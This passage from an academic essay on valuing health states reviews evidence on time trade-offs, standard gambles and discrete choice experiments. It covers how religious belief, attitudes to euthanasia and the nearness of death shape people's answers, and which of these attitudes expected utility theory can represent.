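Asking people the same time trade-off questions twice would help to separate the two explanations. Researchers could use the differences between each person's two answers to estimate the random error in them, then calculate how much of the effect of attitudes that error explains. Abdel Haq and colleagues included a similar check in their survey about life stories by showing people who returned for a second round one pair of lives they had already seen.

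### Telling people what their answers imply

Researchers can also ask respondents whether they accept what follows from their answers. In *Trading people versus trading time*, Damschroder, Roberts and colleagues (2005) did this in interviews with 64 Americans recruited at places such as an airport, a laundromat and a veterans' hospital.

Two of the three groups compared a friend who would live 50 years with paraplegia to another who would live fewer years in perfect health. A person who finds 40 healthy years equally good gives paraplegia a utility of 0.8. If the aim is to maximize QALYs, saving 100 healthy people is then as good as saving 125 people with paraplegia, because 100 / 0.8 = 125.

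The interviewers put this second question directly to one group of 22 people. At the median, their time trade-offs implied that saving 100 healthy people was as good as saving 130 people with paraplegia, but their direct answer was 100 people with paraplegia. When asked directly, 91% valued saving healthy people and people with paraplegia equally, although only 25% of the time trade-offs implied this.

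The interviewers then showed participants the predicted number next to the one they had given, and asked which better reflected their thoughts and whether the two questions raised different issues. About six in ten of the people who had considered paraplegia said the questions were different. One woman said she had first thought about how the condition would affect her, and then about who was more worthy of being saved. A man who could see that his numbers didn't match said, "I still would say the same thing."

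These participants could be right about both answers. A person may be willing to give up ten years of his own life to avoid paraplegia and still think a hospital should value everyone's life equally. In that case, the prediction fails because it applies a preference about his own life to a decision about other people. Health services do the same when they use time trade-offs to set priorities between patients.

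Another group of 22 people chose between saving lives and preventing paraplegia. Their time trade-offs implied that preventing 176 cases was as good as saving 100 lives, but when asked directly, they gave a median answer of 135. The gap is proportionally about as large as the first group's, but individual answers varied too widely for it to be statistically significant. In the third group, which compared severe shortness of breath with leg pain, only 35% thought the two questions were different.

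The respondents in the UK survey had no similar opportunity. If an interviewer had told Ruth that her answers implied that 18 years in one state were as good as 13.5 in the other, she might have corrected her first answer or said that comparing the states directly had changed her mind.

### Predicting real health decisions

The strongest tests compare what people say they would choose with decisions that have consequences. Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues (2018), in *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?*, combined six studies that recorded both. In each, researchers used people's hypothetical choices to predict whether they would accept a real service, such as a vaccination or screening test.

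The models correctly identified 88% of the people who accepted (sensitivity) but only 34% of those who declined (specificity). They wrongly predicted that most of the people who declined would accept.

Overall, the models predicted 636 of 844 decisions correctly, or 75%. This is slightly worse than ignoring the surveys and predicting that everyone would accept, which would have been correct for 638 decisions.

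A newer meta-analysis by Zhang, Ho and colleagues (2025), *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research*, gives better estimates. It combined ten studies and found a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 52%. The table below uses its counts to compare each model's accuracy with that of a rule that always predicts the more common decision.

| Decision | Number of decisions | Model correct | Simple rule correct |
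|---|---|---|---|
| Flu vaccination, Netherlands (2019) | 418 | 94% | 63% |
| Flu vaccination, Netherlands (2020) | 377 | 87% | 65% |
| Bowel cancer screening, Netherlands (2019) | 406 | 97% | 92% |
| Bowel cancer screening, Netherlands (2022) | 568 | 90% | 92% |
| Preventive tuberculosis treatment, Canada | 204 | 83% | 75% |
| Breathing device for sleep apnoea, France | 138 | 64% | 59% |
| Mouth device for sleep apnoea, France | 138 | 62% | 56% |
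| Hepatitis B vaccination of newborns, Netherlands | 247 | 80% | 84% |
| Lifestyle programme for diabetes, Netherlands | 54 | 74% | 76% |
| Chlamydia test, UK | 111 | 81% | 96% |
| Alcohol counselling in pharmacies, Thailand | 162 | 55% | 73% |
| Heart check in pharmacies, Scotland | 133 | 43% | 71% |

The models beat the simple rule in six of the twelve comparisons. The rule has an unfair advantage because it depends on knowing which decision was more common, which someone planning a new service doesn't know. In the Scottish and Thai studies most people declined, so a planner who assumed that everyone would accept would have done very badly.

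The two flu vaccination results show that stated choices can predict individual behaviour well. Both come from one Dutch research team, which used a statistical model that allows for differences between people in what they want and how consistently they answer. Without this team's three papers, the combined specificity falls from 52% to 39%, close to the earlier estimate. Zhang and colleagues caution that something other than the model may explain the team's success.

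The figures have other weaknesses. The two reviews took different counts from some of the same studies. For the breathing device, Quaife and colleagues count 49 decisions and Zhang and colleagues count 138. Some studies lost track of most of their respondents. The diabetes study had records of real decisions for only 54 of its 206 survey respondents. If people who accept a service are easier to trace, the models will look more accurate than they are.

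### Stated and actual payments

People tend to say in surveys that they would pay more than they actually do, a difference economists call hypothetical bias. In *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, Atozou and colleagues (2020) analysed 462 observations from 87 studies and found that respondents overstated what they would pay by a factor of two. Quaife and colleagues cite three earlier meta-analyses in which the median overstatement ranged from 25% to 300%.

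Whether this matters depends on how someone uses the answers. If respondents stated twice what they would really pay for everything, a researcher could still tell that they valued clean air more than a new park. But a government comparing those amounts with the cost of cleaning the air would count the benefit at twice its value. Utilities for health states don't involve payments, so there is no reason to halve them too.

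The form of a question also affects how well the answers predict behaviour. In *How to measure time preferences*, Hardisty, Thompson and colleagues (2013) measured how much less people value gains and losses that are further in the future, either by asking for a matching amount or by asking for a choice between amounts. The matching answers fitted a standard mathematical model of discounting better, but the choices better predicted whether people smoked and paid off their credit cards. This gives some support to Spencer and colleagues' suggestion that choices can capture something that trade-off questions miss.

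### Before, during and after childbirth

Some predictions fail because the person answers in one condition and chooses in another. Christensen-Szalanski (1984), in *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values*, asked women about pain and anaesthesia at several points around childbirth. They preferred to avoid anaesthesia about a month before labour and in early labour, shifted towards avoiding pain during active labour, and again preferred to avoid anaesthesia a month after the birth.

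One explanation is that people give extra weight to the present, so severe pain in the next few minutes outweighs a wish for a drug-free birth, even though the wish seemed stronger weeks before. Psychologists also describe a hot-cold empathy gap, in which calm people underestimate how strongly pain, fear or desire will affect their decisions.

The women had returned to their original preference a month later. If labour had simply taught them that they were wrong to want to avoid anaesthesia, they should still have thought so then. Pain may have temporarily overridden a lasting preference. But the women may also have forgotten how bad the pain was, in which case their preference during labour was better informed.

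In *Getting it right with discrete choice experiments*, Ozdemir and colleagues (2024) surveyed 248 women in a Singapore hospital before labour and compared their hypothetical choices of pain relief with what they later used. According to Zhang and colleagues, both statistical models underestimated how many women would have an epidural, and 60% to 71% of the predictions matched the actual choice.

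### When the choice is the weaker evidence

A failed prediction shows that a person's statement and choice differ, but it can be the choice that misrepresents what the person prefers. Zhang and colleagues describe a Dutch study of where patients went for breast cancer surgery. Researchers expected from survey answers that 58.5% would choose a hospital known for superior care. Only 21.7% did, and most went to hospitals nearby.

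The patients may have cared less about quality than they had said. But the survey described the quality of each hospital, and some patients may not have known about these differences when they made their real choice. Others may have followed a doctor's recommendation. If so, the survey was a better guide to their informed preferences than the hospital records were.

Other people can influence a choice so strongly that it poorly reflects what the chooser wants. One research team abandoned a survey about prostate cancer treatment during testing because they could not ignore doctors' and partners' influence on patients' choices. In a study of childhood vaccination, also cited by Zhang and colleagues, the views of partners, friends, health professionals and others mattered far more to mothers' decisions than the vaccine's features.

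Inattention and weak self-control affect real choices too. Abdel Haq and colleagues give the example of people who believe life is priceless but fail to wear a seatbelt. An economist who assumed that this behavior reflected their true preferences would conclude that they place little value on their lives.

Selection is another problem. The people whose choices researchers can observe may differ from other people, as workers in dangerous jobs probably do. A survey can also question people who would turn such jobs down.

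In the British chlamydia study, women completed the questionnaire and then saw a doctor who offered them the test. The model had predicted that 19 of the 107 women who accepted would decline. Some of the 19 may have changed their minds after talking to the doctor or found it awkward to refuse. Others may have wanted the test all along but been reluctant to say so on a questionnaire. The clinic's record would not show which of these explanations was right.

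## How do religious belief and the approach of death change the answers?

Someone who believes that only God may decide when a life ends might refuse to give up any years in a time trade-off, even if she thinks the illness is as bad as everyone else does. Her answer reflects her views on both the illness and shortening a life, and the usual calculation can't separate the two.

### Attitudes to euthanasia

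Barry, Hobbins and colleagues (2018), in *Euthanasia, religiosity and the valuation of health states*, looked for this effect in Ireland. As part of a national survey, 160 people each valued ten EQ-5D health states. They also said how often they attended religious services, and whether a doctor should be allowed to end the life of a patient who has a painful incurable disease and asks to die. Three quarters said yes, as did more than 40% of those who attended weekly.

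The researchers wanted to know who would call a health state worse than being dead. For such states, interviewers used a version of the time trade-off that adds healthy years before the illness, so respondents can give up some of those years too.

Barry and colleagues analysed the answers with two linked probit models, which add up the effects of several factors and convert the total into a probability. The first used religious attendance and other characteristics to predict support for euthanasia. The second used support for euthanasia, the severity of the state and other characteristics to predict whether a respondent would call the state worse than dead.

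The estimated effects are large. One example is an unmarried woman under 36 in average health, with no children, no higher education and no history of serious illness. In the first model, the chance that she supports euthanasia is 86% if she attends services a few times a year or less, and 38% if she attends every week. In the second model, the chance that she calls the worst EQ-5D state worse than dead is 46% if she opposes euthanasia and 82% if she supports it. For a state with moderate problems in every respect, the figures are 9% and 36%.

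With only 160 respondents, these numbers are imprecise. The 82% could be anywhere from about 55% to 95%, counting only the statistical error in the effect of euthanasia attitudes. The analysis also assumes that religious attendance affects the valuations only through attitudes to euthanasia.

A Norwegian study, *Time trade-off and attitudes toward euthanasia* (2013), measured the effect of these attitudes on the utilities people assign to health states. Respondents valued eight health states with one of two kinds of time trade-off and rated their agreement with euthanasia from −2 to 2. Among the 328 people who answered the ordinary time trade-off, each extra point of agreement lowered the utility by 0.113 on average. The difference between full disagreement and full agreement was therefore about 0.45, almost half the distance between being dead and full health. Among the 484 people who answered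 the version with added healthy years, the difference was about 0.29.

Attitudes to euthanasia did not predict the ratings, which suggests that supporters and opponents saw the health states in much the same way but disagreed about giving up life to avoid them. The ratings aren't necessarily the better measure, though. If a patient would never agree to shorten her life, her doctor needs to know that when choosing between treatments, and a rating scale doesn't reveal it.

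Attitudes to euthanasia are also stated preferences and have the same weaknesses as others. *Attitudes towards assisted dying are influenced by question wording and order*, a survey experiment in Norway, found that 76% supported legalising physician-assisted suicide for terminal disease and 51% supported legalising assisted dying for chronic disease. A person may count as a supporter in one valuation study and an opponent in another because the researchers asked about different patients.

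### Fear of death and reasons to stay alive

People may also be reluctant to give up years of life because there is something they want to live to see. In an online survey reported in *Back to the future*, van Nooten, van Exel and colleagues (2016) asked 1,067 Dutch adults aged 18 to 65 to value three health states, each lasting ten years. About 16% had thought of an event they wanted to witness or an age they wanted to reach. Most of these concerned children or grandchildren, for example a birth or a wedding.

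These respondents gave up 0.58 fewer years out of ten, which raises the utility by about 0.06. A woman who expects her daughter to marry in nine years may refuse to give up more than one year, however bad the illness. The calculation would then give every illness a utility of at least 0.9.

Fear of death had a similar effect. Respondents who rated their fear 100 out of 100 gave up about 0.9 fewer years than those who rated it 0. Supporters of euthanasia gave up 0.23 more years than opponents. This effect was much smaller than in Norway, although only 5% of the Dutch sample opposed euthanasia under all circumstances. Together, the characteristics in the model explained just 8% of the variation in answers.

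Stalmeier and Roudijk (2024), in *What Makes the Time Tradeoff Tick?*, offer one explanation for many of these effects. They draw on terror management theory, which holds that people protect themselves from the thought of their own death by treating it as far off and by finding comfort in self-esteem, close relationships and shared beliefs such as religion. They propose that people with stronger defences of this kind value prolonging life more and therefore give up fewer years. They found that most published results pointed in the direction they predicted, but they counted only statistically significant results, and simpler explanations often predict the same direction.

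*Unconscious death thoughts* (2026) later tested part of this account by randomly assigning 4,572 people to a time trade-off, a rating scale, a reminder of death or a control condition. Everyone then completed unfinished words, a task that detects thoughts of death from answers such as "coffin" where "coffee" would also fit. The average score was 3.24 after the reminder of death, 2.98 in the control condition and 2.86 after the time trade-off. People's scores were also unrelated to the utilities they gave. The time trade-off therefore doesn't seem to prompt unconscious thoughts of death, at least online. The defences could still affect the answers in some other way, but the experiment weakens the main reason for expecting them to.

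### Why the findings on religion conflict

Spencer and colleagues note that earlier research linked religion to both lower and higher time trade-off utilities, though higher utilities are the more common finding. Stalmeier and Roudijk describe six studies in which religion or belief in an afterlife went with giving up fewer years, and one online study that found the opposite. Their method leaves out studies that found no clear effect, of which there are at least two.

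*What Factors Explain Willingness to Trade Time in the Time Trade-Off Exercises* (Augestad, Rand-Hendriksen and colleagues, 2012), a survey of 511 Norwegians, found that neither religiosity nor belief in an afterlife predicted the utilities once the analysis included attitudes to euthanasia. But if faith leads people to oppose euthanasia, and this makes them unwilling to give up years, comparing people with the same view of euthanasia hides the effect of faith. The Norwegian result is therefore consistent with the Irish one, in which religion affected answers through attitudes to euthanasia.

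The other is the Dutch survey, which Barry and colleagues contrast with a Polish study in which people who believed in an afterlife were less likely to give up time. About 96% of Poles were Roman Catholic and more than half attended religious ceremonies every week, so belief in an afterlife usually came with the Church's teaching against hastening death. In the Netherlands, 31% were Catholic and about 40% had no religious affiliation. The Dutch survey also counted belief in reincarnation or any other kind of afterlife. Many of the people it classed as believers may therefore have had no religious objection to a shorter life.

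In the Dutch study, believers gave up 0.21 fewer years than non-believers, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.42 fewer to 0.01 more. The difference narrowly misses statistical significance, but it is in the same direction as the Polish finding.

Religious beliefs can also pull a person's answers in opposite directions. Someone who expects to go to heaven may find death less frightening and give up more years of life. If she also believes she has a duty to preserve her life, she may give up fewer. And if she believes that God rewards patience in suffering, her illness may seem more bearable. Asking how often she goes to church doesn't separate these beliefs, and their overall effect may differ between two equally devout populations.

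The samples and methods also limit what each study can show. About 95% of the Irish respondents who named a religion were Catholic, so the study can compare more and less observant Catholics, but not Catholics with anyone else. The Dutch survey covered a wider range of beliefs but had no separate procedure for states worse than dead, where the Irish study found its effect.

### Do Muslim respondents accept the task?

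Some researchers wondered whether people in Muslim countries would agree to answer such questions. In a pilot study in the United Arab Emirates, 200 Emiratis completed time trade-offs and discrete choice tasks, and the research team judged the methods feasible and culturally appropriate. Elbarazi, Devlin and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of religion on the perception of health states among adults*, then analysed what the participants said about their beliefs.

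Of the 116 people who answered, 94 (81%) said that spiritual or religious beliefs had influenced their responses somewhat or heavily. The other 84 people in the sample did not answer, so the true share could be anywhere from 47% to 89%. Many who explained their answer said that God determines illness and death. Others described health as a gift that a person must protect. One said, "I was always trying not to choose death."

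That remark shows that a respondent can complete the task without accepting its premise. Someone who avoids death in every question gives a full set of valid answers, but those answers reveal little about how bad she thinks each illness is. The Emiratis were reluctant to call any state worse than dead, which raises the utilities of severe states. Unlike respondents in England, they also ranked mobility as the most important aspect of health and pain and anxiety as the least. Elbarazi and colleagues therefore expect higher utilities overall but lower ones for disability.

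All the respondents who explained their answers were Muslim, so the study can't separate religion from other features of Emirati life. Later work supports the conclusion that the methods are usable in the region. In *Valuation of the EQ-5D-3L in Jordan*, 301 people each completed ten time trade-offs, and researchers used the answers to build a national value set. A pilot study in Lebanon, *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D*, reached a similar conclusion about the standard gamble.

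### Exchanging lives for money

Some people also object to exchanging other people's lives for money. Psychologists call such an exchange a taboo trade-off because it trades something people regard as sacred for something they regard as ordinary and replaceable.

Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2026), in *Do we say what we do?*, asked 651 Dutch adults to choose between policies for making more donor organs usable. The policies differed in how many of 2,000 patients on the waiting list would die, patients' quality of life after a transplant, and how much everyone's monthly health insurance premium would rise. A policy involved a taboo trade-off if it was cheaper than the alternative but led to more deaths or a worse quality of life. The researchers estimated how much people would pay to avoid such a policy, beyond what they would pay for the lives and quality of life themselves.

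On average, respondents would pay €3.72 a month to prevent 100 deaths. Religious respondents would pay a further €3.79 to avoid a taboo trade-off, compared with −€2.90 for non-religious respondents, a gap of €6.69. If one policy raised the premium by €5 and led to 600 deaths, and another raised it by €15 and led to 400 deaths, with the same quality of life, the second would prevent 200 more deaths for an extra €10. Preventing those deaths is worth only €7.44, so the average non-religious respondent would choose the cheaper policy. For the average religious respondent, avoiding the taboo trade-off raises the total to €11.23, so they would choose the policy with fewer deaths.

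Other respondents first read a short text, called a cheap talk script, that warned them about hypothetical bias and asked them to consider the real cost. The gap between religious and non-religious respondents then disappeared and even reversed slightly. Smeele and colleagues conclude that the script lowered the inflated amounts that religious people stated and had little effect on other respondents.

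Their estimates don't support the second part of this conclusion. With the two versions of the script, the figure for religious respondents fell from €3.79 to −€0.57 and €0.70, but the figure for non-religious respondents rose by about as much, from −€2.90 to €1.37 and €2.03. If the script only corrected an exaggerated moral objection among religious people, it isn't obvious why non-religious people became more averse to the same trade-offs.

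The averages also don't show whether anyone refused on principle. Many religious respondents may have moderately disliked cheap policies that lead to deaths, or a few may have rejected such policies however much money they saved. No sum of money can represent the second attitude, but the model still produces one. Smeele and colleagues suggest looking for subgroups that use different decision rules, which could help tell these cases apart.

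### People who refuse to trade

Non-traders, who refuse to give up any time, create the same problem in the time trade-off. How common they are depends on the illness and on who is answering. Only two of the 99 Rotterdam students were non-traders, but *Individual differences in the use of the response scale determine valuations* notes that refusals are common when the health state is fairly mild.

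Some people may refuse to trade any length of life for better health because they feel that a health problem below a certain severity isn't worth any loss of life. Others object on religious grounds or want to see their children grow up. Stalmeier and Roudijk cite a study of heart disease in which people with a strong wish to stay alive "at all costs" were reluctant to give up any time.

The questionnaire can also create non-traders. Suppose a man would give up three months out of ten years to be rid of mild back pain, which implies a utility of 0.975. If the smallest amount the questionnaire offers is a year, he will refuse, and the researcher will record a utility of 1.

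Scoring every refusal to trade as 1 can make an average misleading. Suppose 30% of respondents refuse and the rest have an average utility of 0.6. The overall average is then 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72, which describes neither group and possibly no individual respondent. A treatment that replaces ten years in this state with ten years in full health adds 2.8 QALYs based on the overall average, 4 based on the traders' answers, and none based on the non-traders'.

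Some researchers exclude non-traders, as the Rotterdam study did. This would bring the average down to 0.6, but the result would represent only people willing to exchange life for health. Whether that is an improvement depends on why the others refused. If they think the illness is just as bad but won't shorten a life to escape it, 0.6 may be a fair estimate of how bad it is for everyone. If they see no loss in living with it, excluding them makes the illness look worse than the public thinks it is. A refusal looks the same in both cases, so researchers have to ask people why they refused. Even then, a utility function may not be able to represent a principled refusal.

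The average can also change even if nobody's view of the illness changes. If a country became less religious and the share of non-traders fell from 30% to 10%, the average in this example would fall from 0.72 to 0.64. Survey organisers usually match their samples to the population by age and sex, but rarely check religious belief or attitudes to death. Barry and colleagues argue that countries should for this reason update their value sets regularly and be careful about borrowing one another's.

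### When illness or death is near

Most people who answer these surveys are healthy, and many expect to live for decades. Researchers can study the approach of death by comparing people of different ages, but the results are mixed. In Ireland, people over 60 were much more likely than people under 36 to call a health state worse than dead. British and American data in *Preferences for health-related quality of life*, a systematic review, also show utilities falling with respondents' age. In the Dutch survey, older respondents gave up fewer years, although nobody was over 65.

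Age and closeness to death can have separate effects. In the Dutch data, each extra year of age lowered the time people gave up by 0.041 years, and each extra year they expected to live lowered it by 0.024. Someone who grows ten years older usually expects to live about ten years less. Being older reduces the time given up by 0.41 years and expecting fewer remaining years increases it by 0.24, for a net reduction of only 0.17 years out of ten.

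Being ill may matter more than being old. In 1990, Slevin and colleagues reported that cancer patients would accept harsh chemotherapy for a much smaller chance of benefit than healthy people would. Similarly, people in the Irish study who had been seriously ill were less likely to support euthanasia than otherwise similar people who had not. For the young woman described earlier, a history of serious illness would reduce the probability of support from 86% to 62%. Patients also tend to rate their own state of health higher than people who only imagine being in it.

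One reading is that patients know better. A healthy person who hears "unable to walk" may think about the terrible first weeks and overlook the friendships, work and pleasures that remain. *Sick but satisfied* (Dolan, Kavetsos and Tsuchiya, 2013) found that people were more likely to choose a longer life in poor health when the description included high satisfaction, and more likely to choose a shorter life in full health when it included low satisfaction. Standard descriptions leave out satisfaction, so healthy respondents, unlike patients, have to guess it.

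The other reading is that patients have adapted to a loss. A man who can no longer walk may have stopped wanting the things he used to do on foot. He can be sincerely satisfied and still have lost something valuable. Telling healthy people that he is satisfied doesn't settle how bad the loss is, because his satisfaction may depend on lowered hopes.

Religious belief can be part of this adaptation. In *The concept of HRQoL for patients on hemodialysis in Saudi Arabia*, patients described belief in destiny, in the forgiveness of sins through accepting illness, and in rewards in the afterlife. These beliefs helped them cope. A believer would say they reveal what the illness really means, a sceptic might say they make a bad situation easier to bear, and we can't tell from the patients' ratings who is right.

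Loss aversion could partly explain why the two groups answer differently, even if neither is wrong about the illness. A healthy person compares chemotherapy with her present life and sees mainly what she would lose, while a patient with advanced cancer compares it with an early death and focuses on what she might gain.

Healthy people don't know what living with the illness is like, and patients may no longer remember full health clearly, so neither group's preferences are fully informed. A health service still has to decide whose answers to use. Using patients' higher utilities would favour treatments that prolong life over treatments that improve health, which would strengthen patients' claim to be kept alive. But their claim to a cure would weaken as they learned to live better with a disability.

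## Which of these attitudes can expected utility represent?

Hope of an afterlife and fear of being dead change how good or bad a person thinks death is. Expected utility theory can represent both, because it can assign any utility to death. But the standard gamble score then mixes the person's view of death with her view of the illness.

Other attitudes violate one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. A person may refuse every risk of death, be unable to compare two lives, or feel a dread that depends on the odds. No set of utilities can then reproduce her preferences, at least if the outcomes are only states of health and death.

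### Where a person places death

Suppose Paul, Miriam and Tom each rate full health at 100 points and life with the same chronic illness at 80. Paul expects nothing after death and rates death at 0. Miriam hopes for an afterlife and rates death at 60. Tom dreads death and rates it at −100.

In a standard gamble with a chance of success p, Miriam is indifferent when p × 100 + (1 − p) × 60 = 80, so p = 0.5. In general,

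p = (illness − death) / (full health − death).

| Person | Death | Illness | Full health | Standard gamble utility | QALYs from a cure lasting ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul | 0 | 80 | 100 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Miriam | 60 | 80 | 100 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Tom | −100 | 80 | 100 | 0.9 | 1 |

Each of them would lose 20 points by falling ill, but Miriam's answers make the illness look five times as bad as Tom's do. A time trade-off gives the same three scores if the points apply to each year, including the years after death. For Miriam, ten years of illness are worth 800 points, and so are five healthy years followed by five years dead.

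These utilities predict each person's own choices correctly. If a surgeon offers an operation with an 85% chance of a cure and a 15% chance of death, Paul and Miriam accept and Tom refuses. A doctor advising one of them could safely use that person's score. But a health service would be wrong to treat the three scores as measures of how bad the illness is.

A gamble that doesn't involve death would remove the difference. Suppose all three put a more severe illness at 70 points, and a treatment leads either to full health or to that illness. Each is then indifferent about taking it when the chance of success is one third. But QALYs require placing the illness on a scale from dead to full health, which questions of this kind can't do.

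The example also assumes that 20 points mean the same to Miriam as to Tom. Nothing in expected utility theory supports this. Machina (1990) explains in *Choice Under Uncertainty* that a person's utilities can have any zero point and any unit. Miriam's 100, 80 and 60 could be replaced with 100, 50 and 0 without changing any prediction about her choices. Her answers therefore fit both a woman who is hopeful about death and a woman who finds the illness terrible.

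Telling the two apart requires other evidence. In the Norwegian study, attitudes to euthanasia predicted time trade-off answers but not ratings of the same states, which suggests that people like Miriam and Tom exist. This inference holds only if supporters and opponents of euthanasia use the rating scale in the same way.

Wakker and colleagues stress that expected utility deals with one person's uncertain outcomes and doesn't settle how to combine several people's preferences. A government could add up utilities, give priority to the worst off or leave the matter to a market, and all three are compatible with the theory. Setting death at 0 and full health at 1 for everyone is therefore partly a decision about fairness. On the points scale, one QALY is worth 40 points to Miriam and 200 to Tom, but a health service may still want to count a healthy year equally for both, whatever they believe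 about death.

Expected utility can also represent the wish to live until a particular event. The mother whose daughter will marry in nine years may prefer ten years of illness to eight healthy years because only the longer life includes the wedding. Under the theory, she can assign a utility to each life as a whole. Her preferences conflict with the QALY model, which does not account for the wedding.

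### Refusing every risk of death

Esther has chronic pain. She would much rather be healthy, but she wouldn't accept any risk of death for a cure. The continuity condition requires that some mixture of full health and death be exactly as good to her as life in pain, but no such mixture exists for Esther.

No utilities fit Esther's preferences. If full health has a utility of 1 and death has a utility of 0, her refusal of the treatment at every chance of success p below 1 means that life in pain must have a utility at least as high as every such p, and therefore at least 1. But she prefers full health to life in pain, so that utility must also be less than 1. The standard gamble gives her a score of 1 for pain and would give the same score for blindness or paralysis, although she can say which of the three is worst.

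Giving death a utility of minus infinity doesn't solve the problem. Every gamble with some risk of death would then have an expected utility of minus infinity, so Esther should be indifferent between a one-in-a-million risk and a one-in-two risk, which she obviously isn't.

*Value and Unacceptable Risk* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz 2005) discusses a better alternative, lexical priority, in which no gain on a less important dimension can make up for a loss on a more important one. Esther would compare the chances of survival first and consider health only when those chances are equal. Representing her preferences takes two numbers for each option instead of one. She can still meet the other three conditions, and gambles between states of health would still give ordinary utilities for those states.

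Infinite values also arise in discrete choice experiments, for a different reason. In *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments*, Flynn, Louviere and colleagues (2008) analysed interviews with people in England aged 65 and over. The interviewers described 16 lives that differed in love and friendship, security, independence and other respects, and asked whether each was worth living. Of the 282 people who judged all 16, 74% called none of them worse than death. At least 14% said something like "life is always worth living", often adding that life was God-given.

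The logit model has to put death at minus infinity for someone who would never choose it over any life. When one option is worth 5 more than another, the predicted probability of choosing it is 99.3%, and a difference of 10 gives 99.995%, but no finite difference gives 100%. If everyone in a survey would never choose death over any life, researchers couldn't fit the model on a scale with death at 0.

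Researchers can fit a utility model to a mixed sample, but the result depends on how many respondents would ever choose death. Flynn and colleagues showed this by resampling their respondents in different proportions. On a scale where death is 0 and the best life is 1, the worst life was valued at 0.260 when 10% of the sample called at least one life worse than death, and at −0.132 when 75% did. The questionnaire covered quality of life in general and was never intended for QALYs, but the same problem affects any survey that uses comparisons with death to fix the zero point.

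These respondents need not be like Esther. Flynn and colleagues point out that someone who thinks every life is better than death may still accept a shorter life or some risk of death for better health. Paul could hold this view by valuing death at 0 and every living state above 0. The infinite value comes from the statistical model, which assumes that everyone has at least a small chance of choosing either option. Flynn and colleagues recommend asking people to choose between lives that differ in both length and quality.

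It is also hard to establish that someone is like Esther. If the smallest risk in a questionnaire is 1%, refusing it shows only that the utility of the illness is above 0.99. Continuity requires some risk to be small enough to accept but doesn't specify how small, so no finite list of refusals can prove that someone violates it.

### Can a series of small compromises commit her to a gamble?

Some philosophers have tried to show that anyone who accepts ordinary compromises must also accept some risk of disaster. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give a proof that I can illustrate with five lives, each worse than the one before:

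- a: thirty years in full health
- b: thirty years with a mild ache
- c: a slightly shorter life with the ache
- d: a shorter life again with the ache
- e: death tomorrow

A realistic series would need thousands of steps to make each one small, but the reasoning is the same. Suppose Esther finds b exactly as good as a gamble with a 90% chance of a and a 10% chance of c. Likewise, she finds c as good as a 90% chance of b and a 10% chance of d, and d as good as a 90% chance of c and a 10% chance of e. If she may replace any prize in a gamble with something equally good, she can put the second gamble in place of c and the third in place of d. Life b is then as good as a gamble with a 90% chance of a, 9% of b, 0.9% of c and 0.1% of e. She has accepted a one-in-a-thousand risk of dying tomorrow for, at best, relief from a mild ache.

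Esther could deny that small steps lead all the way to death tomorrow. This is plausible for a series of illnesses, because death differs in kind from even the worst of them, but harder to defend for a series of lives that each end a day earlier. She could also reject the rule that equally good prizes can replace each other, which follows from independence. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think the best move may be to question the small exchanges. They compare the argument to the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing enough grains does.

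Stefánsson, in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the same result without assuming independence. He assumes that if the bad outcome of a gamble becomes slightly worse, a change in the probabilities can make up for it. Esther can avoid his conclusion by saying that such compensation stops at the point where an outcome becomes catastrophic. Her position is then consistent, though she has to say where that point lies.

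### Small risks in daily life

People who refuse to trade in a questionnaire still cross roads and drive cars. In Stefánsson's example, someone who has dropped a £5 note crosses back over the street to get it, slightly raising their chance of being killed by a car. If Esther would do this, she accepts a small risk of death for a minor gain, so survival doesn't have absolute priority for her.

Stefánsson, like Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, replies that the fact that people take such risks doesn't show that refusing them would be irrational. Stefánsson adds that the danger may not occur to someone who goes back for the money. These replies defend a person who consistently refuses such risks, but they don't help Esther if she notices the traffic, crosses anyway and then says that she never risks her life for a small benefit.

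Refusing every small risk can also be costly. Someone who turns down a million offers of one dollar, each with a one-in-a-billion risk of death, gives up a million dollars to avoid a total risk of about one in a thousand. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz answer that a single refusal can be reasonable even if a general policy of refusing would not be. But daily life contains many such risks, so a person needs some reason to treat each one as an isolated case.

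A better defence distinguishes between choosing death as a means and accepting a risk of it. Catholic moral theology makes a similar distinction in the doctrine of double effect, which can permit an act that causes harm as a side effect even if causing the same harm as a means would be forbidden. A woman who crosses the street doesn't want to be hit and would welcome a safer route. If she chooses immediate death over ten years in a wheelchair, as the last question in Stalmeier's survey allows, death is her way of escaping the wheelchair. She can consistently refuse to choose death for that purpose and still accept the risk of crossing the street.

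This defence works well for some time trade-offs but less well for the standard gamble. The treatment in a standard gamble resembles a dangerous operation, in which the patient hopes to survive and death is an unwanted side effect. Someone who objects only to choosing death as a means should accept some standard gambles. If she also refuses the gambles she is offered, she may have misunderstood the question, regard any gamble with her life as forbidden, or need better odds. Some believers may see a time trade-off of ten years of illness for seven healthy years as a treatment with a known side effect, while others may see it as an agreement to die early.

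### Lives a person cannot compare

A person violates completeness if she prefers neither of two options and doesn't find them equally good. Suppose Clara has to choose between ten years with failing memory, cared for by her family, and seven years with a clear mind, far from them. She understands both lives but can't say which is better.

Her hesitation could mean that she finds the two lives equally good. One way to check is to improve one of them slightly, say with an extra month in the second. If she was indifferent, that should settle the matter. If she still can't decide, she probably wasn't indifferent.

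Standard questionnaires can't record this well. In a standard gamble, Clara might accept a treatment with a 95% chance of success, refuse one with an 80% chance, and be unable to decide in between. An interviewer who records the midpoint gives her a utility of 0.875, although any figure from 0.80 to 0.95 fits her answers equally well. A range of utilities would describe her better. She would then prefer one option to another only if it had higher expected utility for every utility in the range.

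Some of the 283 people who switched back and forth in Stalmeier's wheelchair question may have been in Clara's position. Others may have been careless, and the pattern of answers doesn't separate the two groups.

### Hope and dread that depend on the odds

Tom dreads being dead. A patient waiting for an operation may also dread dying, and that feeling depends on the odds she faces. Expected utility can still represent her dread by giving death a lower utility if the dread rises in exact proportion to the risk, but not if even a tiny risk causes considerable dread.

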